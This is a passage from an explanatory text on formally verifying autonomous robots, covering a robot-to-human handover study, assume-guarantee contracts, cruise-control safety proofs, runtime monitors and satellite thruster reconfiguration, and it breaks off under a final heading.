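The trials with volunteers revealed two faults in sensing. In seven handovers, the person visibly pulled on the leg, but too gently for the robot to register. In three, the motion-tracking system briefly lost the leg and reported the wrong location. The researchers added the tracking fault to the simulator and lowered the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error.

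They also put the measured error rates into PRISM, but the success rate hardly changed. The rates were measured per handover, but the model applied them to each sensor reading. For pressure, the robot failed to register the pull in 7.1% of handovers. In the model, the robot could keep taking new readings for up to 100 seconds, so an error almost never lasted long enough to matter. In the real trials, a gentle pull could spoil the whole attempt. When the researchers changed the model so that each sensor gives one result per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%.

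The 500 adjusted simulations produced a failure that nobody had seen before. In one run, the control code could not connect to the program that plans the arm's movements, and it crashed because it had no instructions for that situation. If such a crash occurs once in 500 handovers, 100 physical trials have an 82% chance of missing it. A single crash gives only a rough estimate of the rate, and the crash might never happen on the real robot, where the computer has a different workload. Webster and colleagues included it in the PRISM model as a precaution.

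### How much the agreement is worth

The three final figures agree to within 0.2 percentage points, but the result is less precise than that. With 88 successes in 100 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%. That is still narrow enough to support the researchers' conclusion that the robot meets the 60% target and misses the 95% target in this kind of use.

But the attempts may not have been independent. Two of the ten volunteers account for seven of the twelve failures. The researchers found no significant effect of robotics experience or of practice during the trials, but neither test shows whether some people consistently pull more gently than others. If some do, ten people making ten attempts each provide less information than a hundred making one each.

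The final figures are not independent evidence either, because the researchers had used the trial results to adjust both the simulator and the PRISM model. PRISM's last result is simply the product of the four success rates put into it:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first two factors are for pressure and location sensing, the third for keeping hold of the leg, and the last for avoiding the crash. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate. They learned most from the earlier disagreements, which exposed missing events, an incomplete monitor and a misapplied probability.

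Matching one number also doesn't validate a model for other questions. In the final PRISM model, the gripper fails only after all three sensors have approved the handover, whereas the simulated robot dropped the leg while grasping or carrying it. This difference in timing doesn't change the overall success rate, but it would affect an estimate of how often the leg falls while the person is reaching for it.

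### Where all three methods had the same gap

Webster and colleagues also checked seven other requirements, without trying to reconcile the results. The table gives six of them, with the number of cases in which the robot complied:

| Requirement | Physical trials | Simulation | PRISM probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hold of the leg if the person is not ready | No cases | 53 of 53 | 1.0 |
| Hand over the leg if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 0.88 |
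| Always release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 0.998 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Move below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | No cases | Not modelled |

The results in the second row differ because the researchers defined "ready" in two ways. In the physical trials, observers judged whether the person was ready. In simulation, the monitor counted the person as ready only when the sensors reported it, so it could never record a sensor error as a failure by the robot.

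Testing the speed requirement exposed a fault in the robot, which sometimes moved too fast when it reset itself. (The paper's text gives 78 violations in the physical trials, but its table records 78 passes and 20 violations.) Webster and colleagues recommend adding a speed limit for the reset. Their PRISM model contained no speeds or distances, and adding these could have made it too large to check. Dixon also concludes in her talk that formal verification may not be the best technique for requirements about speed or closeness.

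The simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot, although the volunteers often did. The perfect scores in the physical trials are also weaker evidence than they appear, because 25 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

The requirement in the first row matters most for safety, since a robot that lets go too early could drop the leg on someone's foot. The trials could not test it because all the volunteers were ready every time. The simulated person was always ready too, and in the 53 cases a sensor wrongly reported otherwise. In PRISM, the researchers set the rate of false "ready" readings to zero because the trials had produced none, but none could have occurred when every volunteer was ready. Despite the two perfect scores in that row, none of the three methods examined what happens when the person is distracted and the sensors wrongly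 report a firm grip.

Physical experiments can also answer questions about people that a model of the robot doesn't cover. Dixon describes a study at the University of Hertfordshire in which 40 participants carried out tasks with a robot that either appeared faulty or didn't. The faults seemed to lower their opinion of the robot's reliability, but not to determine whether they followed its instructions, which depended more on the task, particularly on whether its effects could be undone. Designers therefore can't assume that people will protect themselves by ignoring a visibly faulty robot's instructions.

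### Rare combinations and wrong models

Testing is worst at finding errors that appear only when several unusual things happen together. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous choice only when three independent sensor faults coincide, and each fault occurs in 1% of trials. All three occur together in about one trial in a million, so engineers would need about three million random trials for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous choice at least once. Each BERT 2 simulation took 69 seconds, and at that speed one computer would need more than six years to run them all. A model checker examines all eight combinations of the three faults, however unlikely they are. Model checking has found errors in satellite code that its programmers had already tested.

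Engineers can aim tests at rare combinations, as Araiza-Illan and colleagues did with UPPAAL. But they must first think of the combinations or get them from a model, so the tests share some of the limits of formal analysis.

On the other hand, a proof inherits every mistake in its model and its requirement. PRISM's first figure of 99.9995% was correct for its model but 12 percentage points too high for the robot. Searching the model more thoroughly would not have helped, because it left out slipping legs, pulls too gentle to register, and crashes. Every correction to the model came from simulation and physical trials, and PRISM revealed no new fault in the robot.

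Model checking had little to find in the handover, though, because the decision to let go needs only three sensors to agree and the modelled person never did anything unexpected. It is more useful when many rules interact, as they do in the Care-O-bot's 31 behaviours, where one task can interrupt another in more ways than a tester is likely to try. It is also quick once someone has written the model. PRISM took less than a minute to build and check the first version of the handover, while 100 simulations took almost two hours.

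This suggests using proof for the program's choices and testing for the physical facts those choices depend on. For the search robot in the collapsed building, testers can use the proof's assumptions to decide what to measure, such as how often the sensors miss someone under real rubble. A runtime monitor can check for some violations of these assumptions while the robot is in use.

Scale is another reason for this division. In Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher says that a rational agent's rules stay fairly transparent as they grow in number, but the methods for proving things about them do not scale so well. He therefore wants to keep the verified agent as small as possible, which means the rest of the robot needs other evidence.

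How much evidence each part needs depends partly on who is in control. Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, list physical testing, simulation, user validation and formal verification as methods for checking a robot that a person operates remotely. They argue that verification has to become stronger as the robot takes over more decisions, because it can't rely on a human to make the difficult ones.

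### Combining methods since the handover study

Researchers in this field now widely accept that they need several methods. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, including Fisher and Dennis, 2022) argues that engineers cannot and should not rely on a single approach. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues) extends the handover study's approach to swarms, combining a formal model of the whole swarm with a simple simulator, a detailed simulator and real robots. The formal model uses data from the simulations, which ties it to observed behaviour but also means that, as in the handover study, later agreement between the two is partly built in.

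*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) surveys 181 papers and finds that 136 (75%) used a single formal approach, while only 31 (17%) combined different ones. Model checking was the most common, with 130 uses, compared with 24 for runtime verification, which checks a system while it operates. These figures measure how often researchers use each method, not how many faults it finds, and combining two formal methods does not include any physical trials.

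*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a way to automate such a combination. Engineers write requirements using templates and describe the robot's software in RoboChart, a modelling language with a precise mathematical meaning. Tools then generate the formal statements to check, run model checkers and a theorem prover, and add the results to an assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Automatic generation avoids the copying errors people make when writing each model by hand, and the theorem prover offers another way to check a design that has too many states for a model checker.

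However, the methods all start from the same RoboChart description. If it leaves out the possibility that the gripper slips, so will every model generated from it, and the model checkers and the theorem prover can give matching results that are wrong about the robot. Webster and colleagues raised this objection to running tests and model checking on a single formal model. They cite a robot navigation team that built its simulator and formal model separately to make shared mistakes less likely. Separate models take more work to build and maintain, but a discrepancy between them can expose an error that a shared model would hide.

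## Combining proofs of a robot's parts and monitoring their assumptions

If engineers check each part of a robot with a different method, they still have to show that the parts work together. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets them do this without building a single model of the whole robot. They write a contract for each component, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They verify each component against its own contract, then check that its assumptions follow from the guarantees of the components that supply its inputs.

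### Joining two contracts

Let A₁ and G₁ be the assumption and guarantee of one component, and A₂ and G₂ those of a second component that receives the first one's output. Engineers prove three statements:

□(A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁)

□(G₁ ⇒ A₂)

□(A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂)

From these they can conclude □(A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂). If A₁ holds at some moment, G₁ holds then or later. At that point A₂ also holds, so G₂ eventually holds. The first and last statements each concern a single component, and engineers can establish each with whatever method suits that component. The middle statement concerns only the link between the components.

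Dennis and colleagues verified a group of satellites in two parts that fit this pattern. A lead agent directs four satellites into a line. Using AJPF, the researchers proved that if a satellite's planning and flight succeed, then whenever it believes it must take the middle position, it eventually believes it has reported being there. In a separate check, they proved that if every satellite eventually reports after receiving its position, the lead agent eventually believes the line is complete.

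The satellite's guarantee almost matches the lead agent's assumption, but the satellite only believes that it has sent a report, while the lead agent has to receive one. The satellite also has to receive its instructions. To join the two results, engineers must therefore assume that messages arrive in both directions. Dennis and colleagues point out that their analysis does not cover corrupted messages or unknown agents. They also proved that a satellite sends its report only if it believes that it is holding the right position. Without this property, the lead agent could declare the line complete based on false reports.

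The lead agent's check covered 1,381 states and took 18 minutes, while the satellite's covered 472 states and took under four minutes. A single model of all five agents could have up to 1,381 × 472⁴ states, or about 69 trillion.

The rule does not work if contracts depend on each other in a circle. For example, if an agent guarantees to choose a destination once the route planner is ready, and the planner guarantees to be ready once it has a destination, both can satisfy their contracts by waiting forever.

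### A car that keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep it a safe distance behind the car ahead. Verifying it requires two proofs. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove what distance is safe, and Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that the program making the decisions respects that distance.

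Let x_f and v_f be the position and speed of the following car, and x_l and v_l those of the leading car. Let A be the greatest possible acceleration and ε the longest time a car takes to react. Emergency braking slows a car at a rate of at least b and at most B. In the worst case, the following car starts to accelerate just as the leading car brakes as hard as it can.

For ε seconds, the following car accelerates at A. It covers a distance of εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v_f + Aε. It then brakes at the weakest rate, b, and needs a further (v_f + Aε)²/2b to stop. Multiplying out the square gives:

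v_f²/2b + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)

The leading car brakes at B and stops after v_l²/2B. The following car must stop before it reaches that point, so the condition for a safe gap is:

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

Comparing the stopping points is enough to rule out an earlier collision too. If the cars touched while moving, the following car would be going at least as fast as the leading car and braking no harder, so it could not stop first.

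In the model, the following car may always brake at a rate between b and B. It may choose any other acceleration only if the condition holds, except that a stationary car may stay where it is. Loos and colleagues proved that if the following car starts far enough back to stop safely, it stays far enough back as long as it obeys these rules. They then extended the proof to any number of cars and lanes, with cars joining, leaving and changing lanes.

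### The missing term

The preprint by Dennis and colleagues omits εv_f, the distance that the following car covers at its current speed while it reacts, from the condition. The original paper by Loos and colleagues includes the term, and the derivation shows that it is needed. Without it, the condition would allow no distance for the reaction time of a car that could not accelerate (A = 0).

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with A = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. The correct condition requires a gap of more than

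112.5 + 1.5 × (0.25 + 15) − 56.25 ≈ 79 m

Leaving out the 15 reduces this to about 57 m. With a gap of 60 m, the shorter formula would classify the car as safe. If the car accelerated for half a second while the leading car braked fully, it would hit the leading car, by then stationary, at about 12 m/s (45 km/h).

AJPF would not detect this error. The property that Dennis and colleagues proved is:

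□(A_car accelerate ⇒ B_car safe)

The agent is proved to accelerate only when it believes that it is a safe distance from the car ahead. A separate Java program evaluates whether the distance is safe and sends the agent the percept "safe". If the program's formula is wrong, the agent could accelerate 60 m behind the car and crash while still satisfying the proved property. The omission may be only a misprint in the paper, but the AJPF result would be the same either way. Dennis and colleagues state that they assume "safe" is calculated correctly.

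The aim was to show that extra goals and rules do not lead the agent to ignore the safety condition. The agent tries to drive at the speed limit and takes account of the driver's use of the pedals. A second version follows the UK Highway Code by keeping to the left lane and overtaking on the right. AJPF proved that this version changes lane in either direction only if it believes the change is safe.

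The AJPF property is also weaker than the motion proof requires. In the motion model, a moving car has to brake whenever the condition fails. The AJPF property only forbids acceleration, so an agent that held a constant speed while the gap closed would satisfy it. The agent's program has a plan to brake when the agent stops believing that it is safe, but the property does not cover that plan. Adding a property that the agent eventually brakes would not be enough, because the motion proof needs the car to react within ε seconds and "eventually" sets no deadline.

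The motion proof itself assumes that cars receive accurate information about each other within the reaction time, that a chosen acceleration takes effect at once, and that the road is straight. It also assumes that cars have no length, but an engineer can correct for that by adding the length of a car to the gap. Loos and colleagues left inaccurate sensors and curved lanes to future work.

### Deadlines in a vehicle platoon

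AJPF cannot check whether a car reacts in time, because it does not support properties about timed behaviour. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) addresses this for a platoon, or convoy, by using AJPF to check each agent's decisions and UPPAAL to check the timing of the whole platoon.

UPPAAL works on timed automata, which are automata with clocks. A state can have a time limit by which the system must leave it, and a transition can require a minimum time to have passed. UPPAAL includes all the vehicles but replaces each agent's program with a timed automaton. AJPF runs the real program of one agent and keeps its search manageable by replacing the other vehicles with an abstraction.

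The AJPF part of the study shows that the agent always follows the platoon's requirements and never deliberately chooses an option that leads to an unsafe state. Timing results could add to this, as the following example with invented times shows. A vehicle asks to join, and the leader's permission arrives within 0.2 seconds. The agent takes up to 0.1 seconds to act on it. The vehicles already in the platoon need 4 to 10 seconds to open a gap, and changing lane takes another 3 to 5, so a single vehicle joins within 15.3 seconds. If two vehicles ask at once or a message gets lost, adding up the delays is no longer enough, but a model checker can explore every possible order of events.

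AJPF could show that the agent in this example never starts to change lane without permission, but not that it decides within 0.1 seconds. Engineers would have to measure the decision time on the vehicle's computer and enter it in UPPAAL as an assumption. The timed automaton would also have to allow everything the agent's program might do. If it left out one of the agent's responses, the UPPAAL result might not apply to the real platoon.

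*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added spatial reasoning to this method for vehicles that join and leave a platoon. Each vehicle has a reservation, which is the space it needs to operate safely, and can also claim space in another lane. If the vehicle decides that changing lanes is safe, it turns its claim into a reservation. This makes it possible to state requirements about space, such as that no two reservations overlap, without calculating each vehicle's exact path.

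### Several tools on one simulated Mars rover

A rover with an arm and a camera mast has more kinds of component than a car in a lane, so one or two verification tools may not suit them all. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues applied four tools to a simulation of NASA's Curiosity in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020). People on Earth make most of the real rover's decisions, and messages take 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. In the simulation, a GWENDOLEN agent makes the decisions.

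The simulated rover starts at point o and patrols three waypoints, A, B and C. It should skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

| What the researchers checked | Tool | Main properties |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | AJPF | If the rover sets off for a waypoint, it eventually believes that it is there |
| How the agent responds to its surroundings | Dafny | The rover selects no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready, and is never at B while radiation there is too high |
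| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4 | Each task starts on the right component, and the sender eventually receives a result |
| Readings during a run | ROSMonitoring | Wind speed and radiation are positive, and if both are below 5, the software classifies conditions as "Fine" |

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers state what must be true before and after each piece of code, and an automated theorem prover checks that the code complies. FDR4 is a model checker for processes that communicate through a sequence of events. ROSMonitoring generates runtime monitors for robots that use ROS.

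Cardoso and colleagues report no faults in the rover's software and give no timings. Their study shows that different tools can verify different parts of one robot, but it does not combine the results into a proof about the whole rover. They proved with FDR4 that the agent eventually receives a result after ordering a movement, and with AJPF that the agent eventually believes it has arrived. The first proof would support the second only under the further assumption that the wheels eventually report success and not failure.

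The Dafny code is also a separate model of decisions that the GWENDOLEN program makes. If the two disagreed about when to skip waypoint B, the Dafny proof would not apply to the program controlling the simulated rover. Cardoso and colleagues did not link the results, leaving that for a later framework.

### Contracts for robots built with ROS

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* develops such a framework for ROS, whose separate programs are called nodes. Engineers first reduce the robot's network of nodes to the few that matter for verification. They write a contract for each in first-order logic, then combine the contracts by applying inference rules by hand. One rule joins nodes in a sequence, as in the satellite example. Others cover a node that sends its output to several nodes, a node that takes input from several others, and a loop.

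The main example is a simulated Jackal rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. It should return to the entrance, waypoint 0, when it finishes or if it finds dangerous radiation. The researchers reduced its software to four nodes and verified each in a different way.

| Node | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Gives exactly one estimated position | Code review |
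| Navigation | Reports arrival at a place if the agent ordered the rover there and Localisation puts it there | 47 simulated journeys |
| Radiation sensor | Labels readings below 120 green, from 120 to below 250 orange, and from 250 red | Proof by hand on a simple model of the node |
| Agent | Inspects each new waypoint, then moves to the next, or returns to the entrance | AJPF |

The agent's contract assumes only that the radiation label is green, orange or red. The sensor's output can only be one of these, so the sensor's guarantee implies the agent's assumption. Combining the contracts proves that if the rover has a single estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantees eventually hold.

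That result is fairly weak because the contracts require little. A localisation program that always gave the position of the entrance would satisfy its contract, which requires one position but not the correct one. Combining the contracts would still be useful if somebody changed the sensor node. If a new version used a fourth label, "purple", for extreme radiation, its guarantee would no longer imply the agent's assumption, and the engineers would know they had to revise the agent's contract.

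The evidence for the navigation node does not fully support the paper's conclusion that the node met its contract. The researchers had set a tolerance of 25 cm in each of two directions, which allows a diagonal error of about 35 cm. The rover stopped 21.4 cm from its target on average, but its worst journey ended 43 cm away. The reported standard deviation of 4 mm must also be a mistake, because results ranging from 8 to 43 cm over 47 journeys imply a standard deviation of at least 3.7 cm.

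Checking the agent exposed a weakness in one of the properties, which required that after arriving at a waypoint, the rover eventually performs the action "inspect". That action does not name a waypoint, so the rover could fail to inspect waypoint 4 and still satisfy the property by inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers added a second version, which requires the agent to believe that it has inspected the waypoint in question.

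A contract can also require more than its writers intended. The agent's third guarantee is meant to send the rover to the entrance when there is no next waypoint. As published, the formula applies to every number i and requires the rover to go to the entrance if waypoint i + 1 does not exist. Waypoint 13 never exists, so the rover must always go to the entrance, even when another guarantee requires it to inspect the waypoint it has just reached. The researchers translated the contract into AJPF's language by hand and applied this rule only at waypoint 12, so AJPF checked the behaviour they intended.

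The inference rules cannot find such a mistake, because they compare one node's guarantee with another's assumption. They may even hide it, because in logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a node with contradictory guarantees would appear to satisfy any assumption of a later node. The paper therefore restricts the rules to nodes that engineers have verified against their contracts. In this example, the translation from contract to AJPF property is informal, so the node could pass its check even though the contract was wrong.

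Engineers also have to compare the contracts with the original requirements. Under its requirements, the rover must abandon the mission if radiation is red, but the agent's contract also sends it back if radiation is orange. This is more cautious, but it can leave waypoints uninspected that the rover is required to visit.

### Turning contracts into runtime monitors

A correct contract may still fail in use if a sensor breaks or a node behaves differently from its model. The VANDA tool translates the guarantees in the ROS contracts into monitors. Each monitor is an extra node that receives copies of the relevant messages and compares them with a formal description of acceptable behaviour. If the messages violate this description, the monitor publishes an error message to the rest of the system.

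For the guarantee about inspection, the monitor checks that at least one of three conditions holds whenever it receives new information: the rover is not at waypoint i, it has already inspected waypoint i, or its current command is to inspect waypoint i. The researchers had to modify the agent to publish some of its beliefs, such as which waypoint it has reached, because a monitor can check only the information it receives.

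The monitor is stricter than the contract, which requires only that the agent eventually give the command. A monitor cannot detect a violation of that requirement, because the command could still come later, so it needs either a deadline or a condition that it can test immediately. A test that is too strict may raise a false alarm if the message arrives after the rover has reached the waypoint but before the agent has issued its command.

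VANDA generates monitors for guarantees but not for assumptions. This matters little within the software, because one node's assumption normally follows from another node's guarantee, which already has a monitor. Assumptions about the outside world do not follow from any node's guarantee, so VANDA's monitors do not check them. If the radiation sensor gave a negative reading, the monitors might report that a later node had broken its guarantee without identifying the faulty reading as the cause. The paper leaves monitors for such assumptions to future work. Cardoso and colleagues had already written such a monitor by hand for the Mars rover, to check that wind and radiation readings fitted the assumptions in their Dafny model.

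Some assumptions in the cruise-control proof are easy to monitor. A program can use timestamps to check that information about the leading car arrives within ε seconds, and it can check that the agent orders braking when the safe-gap condition fails. With only one distance sensor, it cannot check whether the measured distance is accurate, but if two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong. Some violations do not appear in the robot's data. In the collapsed building, the search robot never detected the person who crawled into a square it had already checked, so no monitor on the robot could have reported the movement.

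Researchers can also derive monitors from proofs about motion. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) models a car whose reaction time and braking can vary over time, and presents its proof as a basis for runtime monitoring. Such a monitor could check the car's actual behaviour against the limits the proof assumes.

### The cost of monitoring

The researchers timed the Jackal rover with and without monitors to measure the delay that monitors cause, and averaged the results over 30 runs. In these runs, the rover found dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returned to the entrance. The researchers describe the difference in time as negligible. Earlier experiments with ROSMonitoring also found almost no overhead, as long as the monitors only detected violations and did not try to prevent them.

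A rover spends most of its journey time driving, however, so a short delay to each message would barely change the total. For a car that must react within half a second, engineers would need to know the longest delay to any single message, which they can't get from an average over whole journeys.

A large percentage increase in running time can still be a very short delay. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* compares its monitors with RoboSC, a tool that adds supervisory controllers to a ROS system to enforce its requirements. RoboSC increases the average time of a control cycle by about 957%, but the increase is only 33.5 microseconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels about one millimetre.

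### After a monitor reports a violation

When a monitor detects that something has gone wrong, another part of the robot has to respond. If communication fails, the convoy agents described earlier switch to the controller that keeps a longer gap. The agent in the nuclear waste store only writes "Failure" in its log when the navigation software reports that a movement has failed. The AJPF properties about what the agent does on reaching a waypoint apply only after a successful movement, so they remain true while the rover stands still. An engineer who adds a recovery plan has to verify that plan as well.

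Engineers can instead let the monitor intervene. ROSMonitoring can place a monitor between two nodes so that messages must pass through it, and the monitor can then block a command that violates a contract. This could stop the rover from driving towards a dangerous waypoint. Blocking a wrong command would be a poor response in a car that needs to brake, because the car would still have no command to brake.

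A correct response may also come too late. Suppose worn brakes slow the following car at only 2 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² assumed in its safe-gap calculation. At 30 m/s, it would need a gap of about 199 m, but the calculation treats 80 m as safe. A monitor can measure the weak braking only once the car brakes hard. If the car first brakes hard when the leading car makes an emergency stop, and it has just begun to accelerate, the monitor correctly reports a violated assumption but the following car still hits the leading car at about 22 m/s (79 km/h). If the monitor had found the fault during an earlier hard stop, the car could have kept a longer gap.

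## Verifying the decision to reconfigure

A robot that discovers a broken part in time may be able to keep working by reconfiguring itself, as the satellite does when it moves a thruster to its second fuel line. But a wrong change can end the mission. If the satellite switches lines because of a false reading, it has no third line to fall back on. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) observes that reconfigurable hardware has received much attention, but that self-reconfiguring software remains a challenge. The paper argues that a robot which chooses its own new configuration must be able to explain its reasoning. Luckcuck and colleagues likewise want engineers to model the motives behind such decisions in a verifiable form.

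### Hardware, controllers and plans

The 2014 position paper by the University of Liverpool and its partners in the *Reconfigurable Autonomy* project describes three kinds of reconfiguration. It sets out aims and open questions but reports no experiments or proofs of its own.

If a robot loses a thruster, wheel, arm or sensor, the agent has to arrange for the control system to work without it. A robot that gains a thruster needs a controller that accounts for it. An extra sensor might allow missions that were impossible before, so the agent may also have to revise its goals.

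Engineers may replace a controller without changing the hardware, either because someone found an error in the old one during operation or because a new one performs better. Control engineers call this "plug and play control", and the agent has to manage the transition. Two controllers that each keep a machine stable can make it unstable if the agent switches between them at the wrong moments, so proving that the agent picks the right controller does not prove that the machine will stay stable.

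The agent can also reconfigure itself by changing its goals, plans, knowledge or strategy, or by adopting a different module for planning or learning. This affects verification more directly than a broken thruster does. If the agent's plans change, the program making the decisions is no longer the one that the model checker examined. A broken thruster leaves the program unchanged, and engineers can foresee the fault and use the model checker to test the program against it in advance.

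Adding hardware can undermine a proof too, even if the agent itself is unchanged. If a satellite gains a fourth thruster, its agent could receive a report that this thruster is broken. If the model checker never gave the agent that percept, the verification results do not cover the agent's response to it.

### What the agent must know before a swap

According to the 2014 paper, an agent needs four pieces of information before it replaces a component: what the current component offers, what the new one offers, what the new one requires, and how it interacts with the rest of the system.

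These correspond closely to the contracts that engineers write for separate components. Suppose that the old component assumes A and guarantees G, while the new one assumes A′ and guarantees G′. The swap preserves everything that the rest of the robot relied on if:

A ⇒ A′

G′ ⇒ G

The first condition means that the new component works wherever the old one did, and the second means that it performs at least as well. For example, a new camera might locate objects to within 5 mm instead of 1 cm but need three times as much light. It meets the second condition but not the first, so an agent that compared only the cameras' accuracy would make a bad swap in a dim room.

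The agent may also have to change how it turns measurements into beliefs. The satellite's abstraction engine reports a broken thruster when the fuel pressure falls below 1. If a replacement sensor measured pressure in different units, that threshold would be wrong, and the agent would base its decisions on false reports even though its reasoning was sound.

To give the agent this knowledge, the project proposed describing components in sEnglish, a language in which engineers write specifications as English sentences. Other sentences define each one, down to basic sentences that have simple meanings and program code attached. For example, "replace the failed camera" might mean "stop the failed camera's program", "start the spare camera's program" and "connect the spare camera to the object detector". All the sentences use a shared ontology, which lists the kinds of thing in the system and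 the relations between them.

An engineer can read such a description without learning a new notation, and the robot can act on it. But the researchers call the meaning of sEnglish "semi-formal", and a model checker needs a description whose meaning is fully precise. The description could also be wrong about the component. The 2014 paper leaves the effectiveness of reconfiguration based on sEnglish to later research.

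The paper describes earlier systems that solved parts of the problem. AGATA, which the French space agency CNES and the aerospace laboratory ONERA began in 2004, could reorganise a spacecraft's software during operation using descriptions of its modules. But it could not handle hardware changes, and it had limited ability to diagnose faults caused by several modules interacting. *A General Architecture for Flexible Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Cucco and Fisher, describes an agent that is "self-aware", meaning that it can assess what the robot's other modules are doing.

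### The satellite's possible configurations

The satellite study by Dennis and colleagues includes proofs about an agent that reconfigures its hardware. The satellite has to reach the middle position in a line of satellites and stay there. It has three thrusters, x, y and z, each with two fuel lines.

If a thruster breaks, the agent switches it to its second line, or aborts if the thruster is already on that line. The agent therefore chooses among configurations that the programmers set in advance.

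As with the search robot, a small program delivers percepts at random, and each time the agent acts, AJPF explores every set of percepts that could arrive. The researchers assumed for simplicity that reasoning takes no time but actions do, so percepts never change while the agent is reasoning.

Even four kinds of percept allow many combinations. The program uses eight position names, and the agent could receive a report that it is close to any of them or that a plan for reaching it is available. It could also receive a report that any of the three thrusters is broken, or that any of them is on either of two lines. That makes 8 + 8 + 3 + 6 = 25 separate yes-or-no percepts, and about 34 million possible combinations every time the agent acts.

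The researchers therefore limited each check to the percepts that mattered to it. They also used one placeholder for the names of flight plans, since the agent passes these names on without examining them.

### Reaching the position without a failure

In the simplest check, no thruster could break and no messages arrived from other satellites. The only possible percepts were that the satellite was close to the middle position and that a plan for getting there was available.

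In some of the runs that AJPF explores, neither percept ever arrives, and the agent waits forever. Dennis and colleagues ruled out such runs with two assumptions. With shorter names, and with A for the agent's last action as before, they are:

**Planning succeeds:** □(A request_plan ⇒ ◇B have_plan)

**Movement succeeds:** □(A follow_plan ⇒ ◇B in_position)

AJPF proved that if both assumptions hold, the agent eventually believes that it is maintaining the middle position. With only the assumption about movement, it proved that the agent either eventually believes that it is in position or never believes that it has a plan for getting there. Each check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds on a laptop.

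Engineers would also have to establish that the assumptions hold. Let R be the agent, Π the control system, ψ the assumptions and φ the result. If R satisfies ψ ⇒ φ, and separate analysis shows that Π satisfies ψ, then R and Π together satisfy φ. To show that the satellite really is in the middle, engineers would also need evidence that the sensors never report a position the satellite has not reached. Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee successful movement every time, and suggest combining their result with a calculation of how often movement succeeds.

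### Allowing the thrusters to fail

The researchers then let the random program report that x, y and z were broken, separately or together. They proved that if the planning process succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is maintaining its position or that it has a broken thruster. The written description mentions only the planning condition, but movement presumably has to succeed too, since an undamaged satellite could otherwise travel forever without arriving.

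This result covers failures of all three thrusters, but it shows very little about the decision to reconfigure. The property is satisfied as soon as the agent believes that a thruster is broken, so an agent that then took no action on any failure would still pass.

For a stronger result, Dennis and colleagues added two assumptions about thruster x:

**Changing lines succeeds:** □(A change_line(x) ⇒ ◇¬B broken(x))

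**No irreparable breaks:** □(B broken(x) ⇒ □¬B aborted)

Under these and the earlier assumptions, AJPF proved that the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position, even if x breaks on the way. The random program could report that x was broken, but not y or z.

| Property proved | Thrusters that can fail | Possible percepts | Combinations at each action | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
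| Agent reaches its position | None | 2 | 4 | 33 | 10 s |
| Agent reaches its position despite a failure | x | 4 | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Agent reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken | x, y, z | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The table includes a percept for each thruster that can fail, indicating that the thruster is on its first fuel line. The random program never reported that a thruster was on its second line. This doesn't affect which repair the agent chooses, because the agent's rule checks only whether the thruster is on line 1, so a missing report has the same effect as a report of line 2.

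### Why the stronger property covers only one thruster

Dennis and colleagues found that adding the conditions for y and z made the property's automaton too large to construct in a reasonable time. The size of the program alone did not prevent this stronger check, since AJPF had already explored the program with all three thrusters failing.

AJPF looks for a violation using an automaton that accepts runs in which every assumption holds but the satellite never reaches its position. One assumption is that changing lines succeeds, so after each change the automaton has to track whether the thruster has started working again or the agent is still waiting. It also has to record whether a break has occurred, because an abort after a break would violate the other assumption.

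With one thruster, the property has four assumptions, and with three it would have eight. If the automaton kept one yes-or-no record for each assumption, the possible combinations would rise from 16 to 256. The usual methods of building these automata can produce many more states than necessary, and AJPF must then combine those states with the program's states.

The agent's plans refer to "thruster X" and are the same for all three thrusters, so the proof for x should also hold for a satellite on which only y or only z can fail. It does not cover two failures at once, when the agent may have to deal with a second broken thruster while waiting for the first to recover. A spacecraft designer would particularly want to check that case, since a single leak or power fault might affect several thrusters.

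### An agent that always gives up

Assuming that there are no irreparable breaks also weakens the stronger property. Dennis and colleagues introduce this as an assumption about the environment, but the agent itself decides whether to abort.

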